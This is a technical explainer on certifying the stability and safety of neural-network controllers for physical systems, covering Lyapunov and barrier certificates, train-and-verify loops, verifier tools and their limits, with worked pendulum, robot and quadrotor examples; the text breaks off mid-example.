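# Offline stability certificates and online safety guarantees for learned controllers

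## Learned controllers, stability and safety

A controller is the part of a machine that uses sensor readings to set the motors, valves or control surfaces. Engineers traditionally derive it from equations. Since the late 1980s they have also trained neural networks to do this, because a network can represent a complex control rule and still run fast on cheap onboard hardware. But nobody can tell from the network's weights how the machine will behave.

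Control engineers can prove, before deployment, that the controlled system settles at its target, or they can add a mechanism that monitors or corrects the network's actions while the machine runs. The usual proof establishes asymptotic stability, which concerns where a mathematical model of the system ends up, whereas a safety guarantee covers every state the system passes through, so a system can have either property without the other.

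### A rod, a motor and a network

Take a rod on a motorised pivot, with a neural network that has to keep it upright. The rod and its motor are the *plant*, the physical system under control. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future motion: here the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The *policy* (or controller) is the rule that maps the measured state to an input, in this case a torque $u$. For a rod of length $L$ with a mass $m$ at its end and friction $b$, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give the motion as

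$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta - \frac{b}{mL^2}\,\dot\theta + \frac{u}{mL^2}.$$

The gravity term pushes the rod away from upright, more strongly the further it leans. Once the network's output replaces $u$, the right-hand side depends only on the state. The plant and controller then form a single dynamical system, the *closed loop*. Stability and safety are properties of that loop, so a network that balances one rod may fail to balance a heavier one.

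How much any policy can achieve depends on the motor's torque limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a 1 m rod, a 1 kg mass and a limit of 15 N m, well above the 9.81 N m that gravity exerts when the rod is horizontal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses almost the same pendulum with a limit of 2 N m. This motor can hold the rod still only within about 11.5 degrees of upright, so to raise the rod from hanging, the policy has to swing it back and forth until it has enough momentum.

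*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) concerns a physical two-wheeled balancing robot, 14 cm tall. The robot's state consists of its position, speed, pitch and pitch rate. A small network converts an estimate of this state into a motor voltage a hundred times a second. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future at every step and was too slow for the robot's own computer. The power supply caps the motor voltage at 2 V, so no controller could recover from every lean.

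### Stability: staying near and converging

Place the target state at $x = 0$. It is *asymptotically stable* if two things hold:

- For every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the target stays within $\varepsilon$ of it for all time.
- There is a distance $\eta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\eta$ of the target converges to it as time goes to infinity.

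The definition needs both clauses because neither implies the other. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down stays near its rest position after a small nudge but swings for ever. A dial pointer that turns only clockwise, slowing as it nears twelve and coming to rest there, converges to twelve from any position, but a nudge just past twelve sends it round the whole dial first.

The definition doesn't specify how long convergence takes, or how far from the target the system can start and still converge. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. Engineers usually can't determine its exact shape, so they prove that some simpler set lies inside it.

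That simpler set is normally a *sublevel set*, the states where some function $V$ is at most a constant $c$. If $V$ is a bowl with its lowest point at the target, the sublevel set is the part that water covers when it fills the bowl to height $c$. The set is useful if it is *forward invariant*, meaning that no trajectory leaves it once inside.

### Safety: never leaving

A safety specification defines an *allowed set* of states and needs no target. The system is safe if its trajectories never leave that set. Suppose the specification allows the rod to lean up to 30 degrees, and the rod with the weak motor is at rest at 20 degrees. This state is allowed, but gravity exerts a torque of about 3.4 N m and the motor can exert only 2 N m, so the rod will fall past the limit whatever the network does. Engineers therefore look for a *safe set*, a part of the allowed set that is forward invariant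 or that suitable inputs can make forward invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a closed loop as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant.

A rod that wobbles for ever between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right satisfies this specification perfectly well. It is not asymptotically stable.

In 1977 Leslie Lamport drew a similar contrast in his work on program correctness, separating safety properties ("bad things" do not happen) from liveness properties ("good things" eventually do). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. An execution that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of execution. In the rod example, a log entry of 31 degrees at 4.2 seconds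 is enough to establish a safety violation, but an hour of wobbling does not settle whether the rod converges, because it could still come to rest later.

Ames and colleagues accordingly class asymptotic stability with liveness and invariance with safety. This is slightly imprecise, because only the convergence part of asymptotic stability is strictly a liveness property. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the "staying near" clause is a safety property, since a trajectory that violates it does so at a definite moment. Such mixtures are normal, as Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline also changes the classification. "Within one degree of upright after five seconds" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment.

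Finite testing cannot confirm safety or liveness properties, since an hour without a violation does not rule out a later one. Researchers are therefore interested in proofs. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rely on an invariance argument, while liveness proofs rely on a well-foundedness argument, in which some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

### Certificates: from points to trajectories

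Control theory expresses both arguments as *certificates*. A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy certain conditions. If those conditions hold at every point of a region, they prove a property of all trajectories there.

The certificate of stability is the *Lyapunov function*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced it in 1892. Its conditions are

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region.}$$

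For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the requirement is that $V$ be lower at the next state than at the present one. The certificate of safety is the *barrier function* $h$, non-negative exactly on the safe set, with

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. (Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign, with $h$ at most zero on the safe set.)

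A condition on single points can determine what happens over unlimited time because the closed loop has no free input, so the velocity of the state at $x$ depends only on $x$. By the chain rule, the rate at which $V$ changes as a trajectory passes through $x$ is the gradient of $V$ at $x$ multiplied by that velocity. The sign of this product throughout a region therefore shows whether $V$ rises or falls along every trajectory there, without simulating any of them.

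Suppose $V$ falls along trajectories everywhere in a bounded sublevel set $\{V \le c\}$ except at the target. A trajectory cannot leave this set, because $V$ would have to rise above $c$. The set is therefore forward invariant, and the condition continues to apply. The same holds for smaller values of $c$, whose sublevel sets shrink around the target, and this gives "staying near". For convergence, if $V$ levelled off at a positive value, the trajectory would remain in a closed band away from the target, where the rate of fall has a positive minimum. $V$ would then eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. So $V$ tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

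The argument fails if part of the sublevel set extends outside the region where the condition holds. Detailleur and colleagues therefore first found a function that decreases throughout an ellipsoid around the robot's balanced state, then searched for its largest sublevel set that fits inside the ellipsoid. A region proved in this way tends to be smaller than the true region of attraction. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), where a network holds an iron ball at a set height, the Lyapunov function also decreases well outside any sublevel set that fits in the chosen domain. The authors infer that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That is likely, but a decrease in $V$ at a point does not by itself ensure that the trajectory stays where $V$ decreases.

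On the boundary of the safe set, where $h = 0$, the barrier condition requires $\dot h \ge 0$, so the trajectory cannot leave. Mitio Nagumo established this boundary criterion in the 1940s. Inside the set, $h$ may fall, but only at a limited rate. If $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ for some constant $\kappa > 0$, then $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The trajectory is otherwise unconstrained. A Lyapunov function constrains it more, because it also makes every smaller sublevel set invariant. Ames and colleagues consider this needlessly restrictive when safety is the only aim.

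In both cases, the difficulty is showing that the condition holds at every state. Long and colleagues tested a relaxed Lyapunov condition, which requires $V$ to fall only on average over several steps. It held at all 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum and all one million of a pole on a cart. This is good evidence but not proof, because the condition could still fail between samples. Dawson and colleagues likewise treat a perfect score on sampled points as only statistical support.

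### Offline and online

*Offline certification* means completing a proof about the closed-loop model before deploying the controller. For example, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a pendulum controller and its Lyapunov function together, then verifies the pair over a region of states. Such a proof covers every state in the region, including those never tested, but it applies only to the model. Detailleur and colleagues proved stability for a linear model of their robot that assumes it moves in a plane and has no play in its gears, but the actual gears have play.

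An *online guarantee* is a property that some component enforces or checks during operation, using the measured state. The component has to handle only the current state, but it must finish before the next control step, and it depends on the sensors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for having both offline and online guarantees, because evidence from before deployment leaves a gap when environments change, perception errs and models are incomplete. It describes runtime enforcement as a practical way to narrow that gap.

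### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to minimise a total cost (or maximise a reward). A cost $k$ steps ahead is usually weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. This objective includes neither stability nor safety, so even an optimal policy can lack both.

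Long and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal for a discounted cost and still fail to stabilise the plant. Their example is the one-dimensional plant $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$ with stage cost $x^2 + u^2$, which the optimal policy stabilises if and only if the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $1/3$. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the optimal policy multiplies the state by about 1.38 at every step. The stage cost therefore grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, but the discount shrinks it by a factor of five, so the total stays finite while the state diverges. Raising $\gamma$ can also destabilise the loop. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional plant whose optimal loop is unstable for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable on either side.

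Practitioners mostly choose discount factors much closer to 1, where optimal policies for such linear plants are stable. But a trained network is only approximately optimal, and *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a condition on how far from optimal a policy can be for the stability argument to hold. When training ends, nobody has yet checked whether the network meets any such condition. Long and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning policies often settle near the target instead of at it, which falls short of asymptotic stability, and they exclude a small ball around the target from their test.

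Learned controllers have no safety guarantee by default either. The usual remedy within reinforcement learning is to assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and keep the expected total within a budget. This bounds the average cost across trajectories, not the cost of each one, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. If every violation costs 1 and the budget is 1 per run, a policy that commits no violations in ninety-nine runs and a hundred in the next is within budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same defect and adds a runtime check on each action. Budgets in research are often loose. *SB-TRPO* (2025) cites a threshold of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tasks, and argues for zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of exactly zero would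 mean that violations occur with probability zero. But training only approaches zero expected cost, and experimenters estimate that cost from a finite number of runs.

### Four combinations

Stability and safety guarantees that training does not provide must come from a separate method, and either property can be guaranteed offline or online.

| | Proved offline, for the model | Secured online, from the measured state |
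|---|---|---|
| **Stability** | A Lyapunov function shows that every trajectory from a certified region converges to the target | A filter alters the policy's action where necessary, so that a Lyapunov function falls at each step |
| **Safety** | A proof shows that a set inside the allowed set is forward invariant under the policy | A filter replaces an action that would take the plant out of the safe set |

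Safety can also be certified offline and stability enforced online, although the best-known examples are offline Lyapunov proofs of stability and online safety filters. The method in *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (2024) solves an optimisation problem at every time step, with a Lyapunov decrease as one of the constraints. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) extends an online safety mechanism with guarantees that range from bounded convergence to asymptotic stability, and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance task.

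A method can also belong to both columns. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses one certificate for both offline and online safety. A verifier first proves offline that a learned set is forward invariant under a backup policy. In operation, a filter around any other policy predicts the plant's state one step after the proposed action, and applies the backup action if the proposed one fails the safety check. The online guarantee therefore depends on the offline proof, and it assumes that the model used for the one-step prediction is exact.

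## How a neural controller is proved stable before deployment

Proving a neural policy stable requires a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, and there is no general method for finding one for a nonlinear plant. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural network $V$ as a candidate Lyapunov function together with the policy, while a separate program searched for states where $V$ violated the Lyapunov conditions. Later methods have kept this overall structure but replaced nearly every component.

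### The train-and-verify loop

Computer scientists call the scheme counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It has five steps:

1. Choose a bounded region of states around the target, usually a box.
2. Train the policy and $V$ on states from that region, with a loss that penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions.
3. Pass the trained pair to a verifier, a program that either proves the conditions throughout the region or returns states where they fail.
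4. Add those states, the counterexamples, to the training data and train again.
5. Stop when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

The region has to be bounded because verification over the unbounded state space is undecidable if the closed loop contains sines or the activation function tanh, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* notes.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses a typical loss. The plant moves from $x$ to $f(x,u)$ in one time step, and the policy $\pi$ sets $u$. Each training state $x$ then contributes

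$$\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a\min(\|x\|,b)-V(x)\big)\;+\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(V(f(x,\pi(x)))-V(x)+m\big),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ equals $s$ if $s$ is positive and zero otherwise. The left-hand term penalises a $V$ that is too low away from the target. The right-hand term penalises a $V$ that fails to drop by at least the margin $m$ in one step. The constants $\beta$, $a$ and $b$ are settings. For a model in continuous time, $\dot V$ takes the place of the difference between steps.

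A suitable network design makes part of this loss unnecessary. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, take any network $\phi$ and, with the target at zero, set

$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(0)|+\|(\varepsilon I+R^\top R)\,x\|_1 .$$

This function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any small $\varepsilon>0$ and any trained matrix $R$, so only the decrease condition still needs a proof.

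The policy must also output exactly the input that holds the plant at the target. Otherwise the target is not a rest point and no trajectory can settle there. Yang and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the policy network's output at the target and adding the correct holding input. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of this kind in the published code for the path-following task of *Neural Lyapunov Control*. Staying on the path takes a constant non-zero steering input, but the code forced the input to zero. The stability guarantee for that task was therefore void, regardless of the verifier's result.

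Training the policy and $V$ together from random weights often fails to converge. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* therefore first trains the policy network to imitate a linear controller designed for the plant's behaviour near the target. It then trains $V$ with that policy fixed, and finally trains both networks together.

Verifiers are slow, so most counterexamples now come from a faster search called projected gradient descent. It starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that worsens the violation of the stability condition, and returns any state that leaves the search box. Earlier methods ran a verifier during training. Yang and colleagues found that counterexamples from the faster search were enough to guide training, and ran the verifier only afterwards.

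### Why a passed test is not a proof

Li and colleagues use a pole balanced on a cart to show how much sampled tests can miss. They applied three increasingly strict tests: simulation from random states, gradient-based search for counterexamples, and formal verification. After the first stage of training, every policy passed the simulation test but failed the other two. After a second stage of training on counterexamples, every policy passed all three.

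On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer gradient searches often still found violations. A violation means that $V$ is not a valid certificate, though the quadrotor may still converge. The only evidence for convergence is therefore the simulated trajectories.

Gradient search can miss violations too. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier of the same name on candidate functions that are almost valid. One candidate, for a two-link robot arm, had violations in only one of the network's many linear pieces. Hyperlyve found a violating state in 13 seconds. A leading competing verifier that begins with a gradient search took 53 minutes, and another had found nothing after an hour.

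### From a verified box to a certified region

A trajectory can leave the box while $V$ is still falling, so a decrease throughout the box does not guarantee convergence from all of it. One of Yarbrough and colleagues' test systems is a good example:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2 .$$

They verified a Lyapunov function for it on the square where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10. At the corner $(10,10)$, $x_1$ increases at a rate of 90, so a trajectory starting there leaves the square immediately. This system does converge from every starting point, but a decrease condition on the square cannot prove that.

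The certified region is therefore a sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the box. In continuous time, any level $c$ below the minimum of $V$ on the box's boundary is enough. A discrete-time plant could jump over the boundary, so *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* surrounds the box with a shell wide enough to contain every state outside the box that the plant can reach from inside in one step. Let $c^*$ be the minimum of $V$ over the shell. If a state $x$ in the box has $V(x)<c<c^*$, then $V$ is lower still after one step, so the new state cannot lie in the shell and must be in the box. The same argument applies at every later step, so the trajectory never leaves the box and $V$ keeps falling.

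This procedure certifies only part of the verified box. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional plant, $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1u_t$, with the policy $u=-x$, which shrinks every state by a tenth per step. Every trajectory that starts in the square $[-1,1]^2$ stays there and converges. But if $V$ is the squared distance from the target, the largest sublevel set inside the square is a disc that covers only 79 per cent of the square.

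They therefore verify a weaker condition. For every $x$ in the box $B$, with next state $x^+$, they require

$$\big(V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^+\in B\big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(x)\ge\rho .$$

Here $\kappa>0$ sets a minimum rate of decrease, and the certified region is the part of the box where $V(x)<\rho$. This region can extend to the sides of the box. States with $V(x)\ge\rho$ satisfy the condition automatically because the proof makes no claim about them. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the older condition proved impossible to satisfy, as gradient search always found violations somewhere in the box. That condition requires $V$ to decrease even at states from which the quadrotor may never recover.

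### Four kinds of verifier

A verifier has to show that $V$ decreases at infinitely many states, so it bounds the change in $V$ over a whole cell of states at a time and splits a cell when the bound is too loose. The main kinds of verifier differ in how they compute the bound and choose the cells.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* used a satisfiability solver, and many later methods for continuous time use one called dReal. The user gives dReal the negation of the desired claim, which is that some state in the region violates a condition. dReal evaluates this formula with interval arithmetic, replacing each variable by its range over a cell. If the range for $\dot V$ lies entirely below zero, the cell contains no violation and dReal discards it. Otherwise dReal halves the cell and repeats. If a cell becomes narrower than a chosen tolerance and is still undecided, dReal reports it as a violation.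 The tolerance can therefore cause dReal to reject a valid $V$, but not to accept an invalid one.

Interval arithmetic gives valid but often loose bounds because it treats repeated appearances of a variable as unrelated. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it bounds $x-x$ by −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. A neural network uses each state variable many times, so the solver has to divide the region into very small cells to tighten the bounds.

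Mixed-integer programming makes use of the structure of ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $\hat z$ and outputs $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$. If $\hat z$ lies between $-p$ and $q$ over a cell, with $p$ and $q$ positive, the following constraints describe the neuron exactly:

$$\hat z=z-s,\qquad 0\le z\le q\,a,\qquad 0\le s\le p\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $s=0$, so the neuron passes its input through, while setting $a=0$ forces the output to zero. An optimisation program then maximises $V(x^+)-V(x)$ over the cell, and if the maximum is negative, $V$ decreases throughout the cell. Neurons that stay on or off across the whole cell need no binary variable, but $k$ neurons that can switch within it allow up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off states.

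The constraints have to be linear, but most plants are nonlinear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) therefore approximates the plant with another neural network. It also trains neural policies, whereas the 2019 work produced linear policies with neural Lyapunov functions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* keeps the plant's original equations and bounds them above and below with linear functions on each cell. The computed maximum may then be too high but never too low, so a negative value is still a proof.

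Bound propagation applies the same enclosure to the whole calculation. Over each box, it bounds every nonlinear operation above and below by straight lines. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear function that bounds the change in $V$ and whose extreme value over the box is easy to compute. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and computes a tighter bound on each part, which is called branch and bound. The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

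Yang and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with a mixed-integer verifier on networks that the mixed-integer verifier's developers had trained. For a pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the mixed-integer verifier took 448. For a planar model of a vertical take-off aircraft, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds, respectively. The mixed-integer verifier was slightly faster on a simple pendulum, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its 11 seconds starting up.

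The speed allowed Yang and colleagues to certify policies that do not measure the full state. One balances a pendulum using only its angle, and another steers a planar quadrotor using six lidar beams. Each needs an additional network to estimate the missing state variables, and the proof must also cover the estimation error. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor.

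Hyperlyve enumerates the polyhedral pieces into which a ReLU network $V$ divides its input space. Within each piece, $V$ is a linear function plus a constant, so its minimum is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that $V$ is positive. The decrease condition involves $\nabla V\cdot f(x)$, where $f$ is the closed-loop dynamics. Since $\nabla V$ is constant within each piece, the only nonlinear part is $f$, which Hyperlyve bounds using branch and bound.

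To find all the pieces, Hyperlyve starts in one and crosses each of its faces in turn. Crossing a face switches at least one neuron on or off and leads into a neighbouring piece. Each layer subdivides the pieces of the layer before it, and these subdivisions are independent, so many processor cores can work on them at once. In one test, Hyperlyve enumerated 6.4 million pieces of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, while two other enumeration tools had not finished after an hour.

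### How far the proofs reach

The size of the certified region depends on training as much as on verification. The box from which training states are sampled limits the region if it is too small, but if it is too large, almost every sampled state lies outside the region of attraction. For the pole on a cart, the region that Li and colleagues eventually found occupied less than 1 per cent of their training box.

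They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the region of attraction exactly. Let $\phi(t,x)$ be the state at time $t$ of a trajectory that starts at $x$, and define

$$W(x)=\tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^\infty\|\phi(t,x)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

with positive constants $a$ and $p$. The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole trajectory. It is zero at the target and grows without limit towards the edge of the region of attraction. Where it is infinite, $W$ is set to 1. The region of attraction is then the set of states where $W<1$.

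Li and colleagues train $V$ to approximate this function. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so they simulate only a fraction of a second and use $V$ at the end point to estimate the rest of the integral. They draw some training states from where $V$ is below a threshold close to 1 and others from where it is almost exactly 1, which gives examples on both sides of the estimated edge. They occasionally enlarge the box to contain the furthest points that converging trajectories reach. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

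The resulting regions are larger in volume than those of earlier methods, by a factor of about five for the pendulum, 330 for the pole on a cart and 150,000 for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Comparing volumes exaggerates the gain in higher dimensions, since a six-dimensional region with 150,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction. The quadrotor figure also relies on gradient search, with no formal proof of convergence.

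The time needed for formal proofs grew quickly with the number of state variables. For systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. For the pole on a cart, which has four, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result. For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified the decrease only in an extremely thin band around the edge of one sublevel set. This took 58 hours and proves that trajectories cannot leave the set, but not that they converge.

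Verifiers can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found that the mixed-integer code they compared against had skipped parts of the box for the take-off aircraft, and that a corrected version could not complete the proof. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, offers some protection by running many tools on the same problems. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers also tightened their rules on rounding, so that only an exact counterexample can now overturn a claimed proof. In earlier years, one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct, even if the counterexample violated the property only within a numerical tolerance.

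One of the 2026 benchmarks asks tools to verify Lyapunov conditions for a planar quadrotor under a neural policy, in randomly chosen rings between two levels of $V$. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation. The time limits for each benchmark total at most six hours, which rules out proofs as long as the ones Li and colleagues ran. α,β-CROWN ranked first among thirteen tools and Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, ranked second, but this ranking combines all the benchmarks, many of which are unrelated to control.

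The *Hyperlyve* paper reports some of the most extensive recent results. Yarbrough and colleagues compared their full train-and-verify loop with that of Li and colleagues and with Fossil and LyZNet, two tools that use dReal. The table gives average times in seconds for some of the systems they tested, with a limit of one hour per run. The times for Li and colleagues' Zubov-based method include training.

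| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Zubov-based method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system above, smaller box | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Same system, box ten times wider in $x_1$ | 2 | over 1 hour | 175 | over 1 hour | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural policy | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm with neural policy | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
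| Epidemic model | 4 | 3.1 | over 1 hour | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 |

The impressive ten-dimensional result is for a model of an epidemic spreading through a network, which has no control input and therefore no neural controller. Only the pendulum and the arm have neural policies, both trained beforehand because Hyperlyve cannot yet train policies. The run for the arm took 53 of the 60 minutes allowed.

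The tools also used different networks and did not all certify the same kind of region. A separate experiment compared Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck more cleanly by giving them the same valid Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve verified the arm's function in 143 seconds and those for epidemic models with seven to ten variables in about 3 seconds each. The other two tools ran for more than an hour on each of these. Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds compared with 11.7.

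Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in the region, and likewise to decide whether $V$ decreases along trajectories. A violating state, once found, is quick to check, but there is no known form of proof that $V$ is valid that is always as short and as quick to check. A verifier that handled every case in polynomial time would imply P = NP.

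The proof that the decrease condition is hard to verify starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a quadratic function $G$ is nonnegative anywhere in a polyhedron. Suppose every component of the gradient of $V$ equals 1 on one piece of the network, and the plant's velocity components add up to $G$. Then $\nabla V\cdot f=G$, so $V$ fails to decrease exactly where $G\ge 0$. A fast method for verifying the decrease condition would therefore also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

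This result concerns the worst case and does not rule out fast proofs for particular systems. In Hyperlyve's experiments, the number of state variables did not reliably predict difficulty. The Lyapunov function for the ten-variable epidemic model had 24 neurons and about 107 pieces. The Lyapunov function for the four-variable arm had about 3,000 pieces, and the arm's closed loop included a policy with four layers of 64 neurons, which is much harder to bound than the epidemic equations.

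### The hole at the target

All these verifiers exclude a small region around the target. $V$ and its rate of change are both zero at the target and tiny near it, so any slightly loose bound will include zero, however often the verifier splits the cell. Yarbrough and colleagues put the radius of the excluded region at about 0.1 for the method of Li and colleagues (after rescaling), 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.0001 for Fossil. Hyperlyve excludes a radius of 0.000001, close to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The radius can be this small because Hyperlyve has to bound only the closed loop, whereas the others bound the closed loop and a curved $V$ together.

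*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a neural network satisfying the Lyapunov conditions exists, but the proof excludes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the target.

With a hole, the verifier proves less than asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues define the hole as the sublevel set $\{V\le c_1\}$ and verify that $V$ decreases between $c_1$ and a higher level $c_2$. They also check that no trajectory escapes through the sides of the box. Together, these checks prove that every trajectory starting with $V\le c_2$ enters the hole in finite time and stays there, which engineers call practical stability. Inside the hole, the plant might settle slightly off target or circle the target for ever. In Li and colleagues' formally verified examples, the hole takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region, which may be good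 enough for many machines.

Closing the hole requires a different argument, based on how the closed loop behaves very near the target. There it has the form

$$\dot x=Ax+g(x),$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the partial derivatives of the closed loop at the target and the remainder $g$ shrinks with the square of the distance. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, the linear term drives small deviations to zero exponentially. Close enough to the target it outweighs $g$, so the target is asymptotically stable. (For a plant that moves in discrete steps, every eigenvalue must have magnitude below 1.) Computing the eigenvalues takes a fraction of a second.

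The eigenvalues do not show how close is close enough, and the argument closes the hole only if it works throughout the hole. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* therefore adds a condition on the hole's size. It constructs a second, quadratic Lyapunov function $x^\top Px$ for use near the target and shows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^\top Px\;\le\;-\big(\lambda_{\min}(Q)-K\|x\|\big)\,\|x\|^2,\qquad Q=-(A^\top P+PA).$$

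Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ denote the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and $K$ measures how strongly the closed loop curves away from its linear approximation. The quadratic function therefore decreases within a radius $r=\lambda_{\min}(Q)/K$ of the target. Its sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and the hole must fit inside one that lies within radius $r$. Such an ellipsoid exists if the hole's radius is below $r\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P)/\lambda_{\max}(P)}$.

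The paper applies this to its magnetic levitation system, in which an electromagnet holds an 84-gram iron ball at an air gap of 7 mm. The verified region extends 1.5 mm either side of that gap and includes ranges of magnetic flux and momentum. After each variable is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the hole has a radius of 0.04, or 0.06 mm of air gap. dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions everywhere else in the region. The largest real part among the eigenvalues of $A$ is −7.48, so the target is asymptotically stable. The hole's radius is also below the computed limit of 0.0617, and the paper concludes that every trajectory starting in the certified region converges to the target.

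The argument applies only if the closed-loop dynamics have continuous second derivatives near the target. With a tanh policy, they do if the plant's equations do. A ReLU policy may have a kink at the target, in which case no single matrix $A$ describes the motion there.

The value of $K$ is less well supported. It was estimated as the largest curvature among densely sampled states, which again leaves the states in between unchecked. The samples also came only from inside the hole, although the ellipsoid that contains the hole extends beyond it. The eigenvalues still prove convergence from some neighbourhood of the target, but proving that this neighbourhood covers the hole would require a rigorous bound on the curvature over the whole ellipsoid, which interval arithmetic could supply.

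## What a stability proof says about safety

A verified Lyapunov function proves that every trajectory starting in the certified region converges to the target. Before it converges, a trajectory may pass through any part of the sublevel set that the proof relies on, including any part outside the allowed set. If the whole sublevel set lies inside the allowed set, the proof also guarantees safety.

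### A stable loop that leaves its allowed set

Take a closed loop with two state variables:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+4x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2 .$$

Each variable decays towards zero, but while $x_2$ lasts it also pushes $x_1$ in its own direction. A Lyapunov function for this loop is

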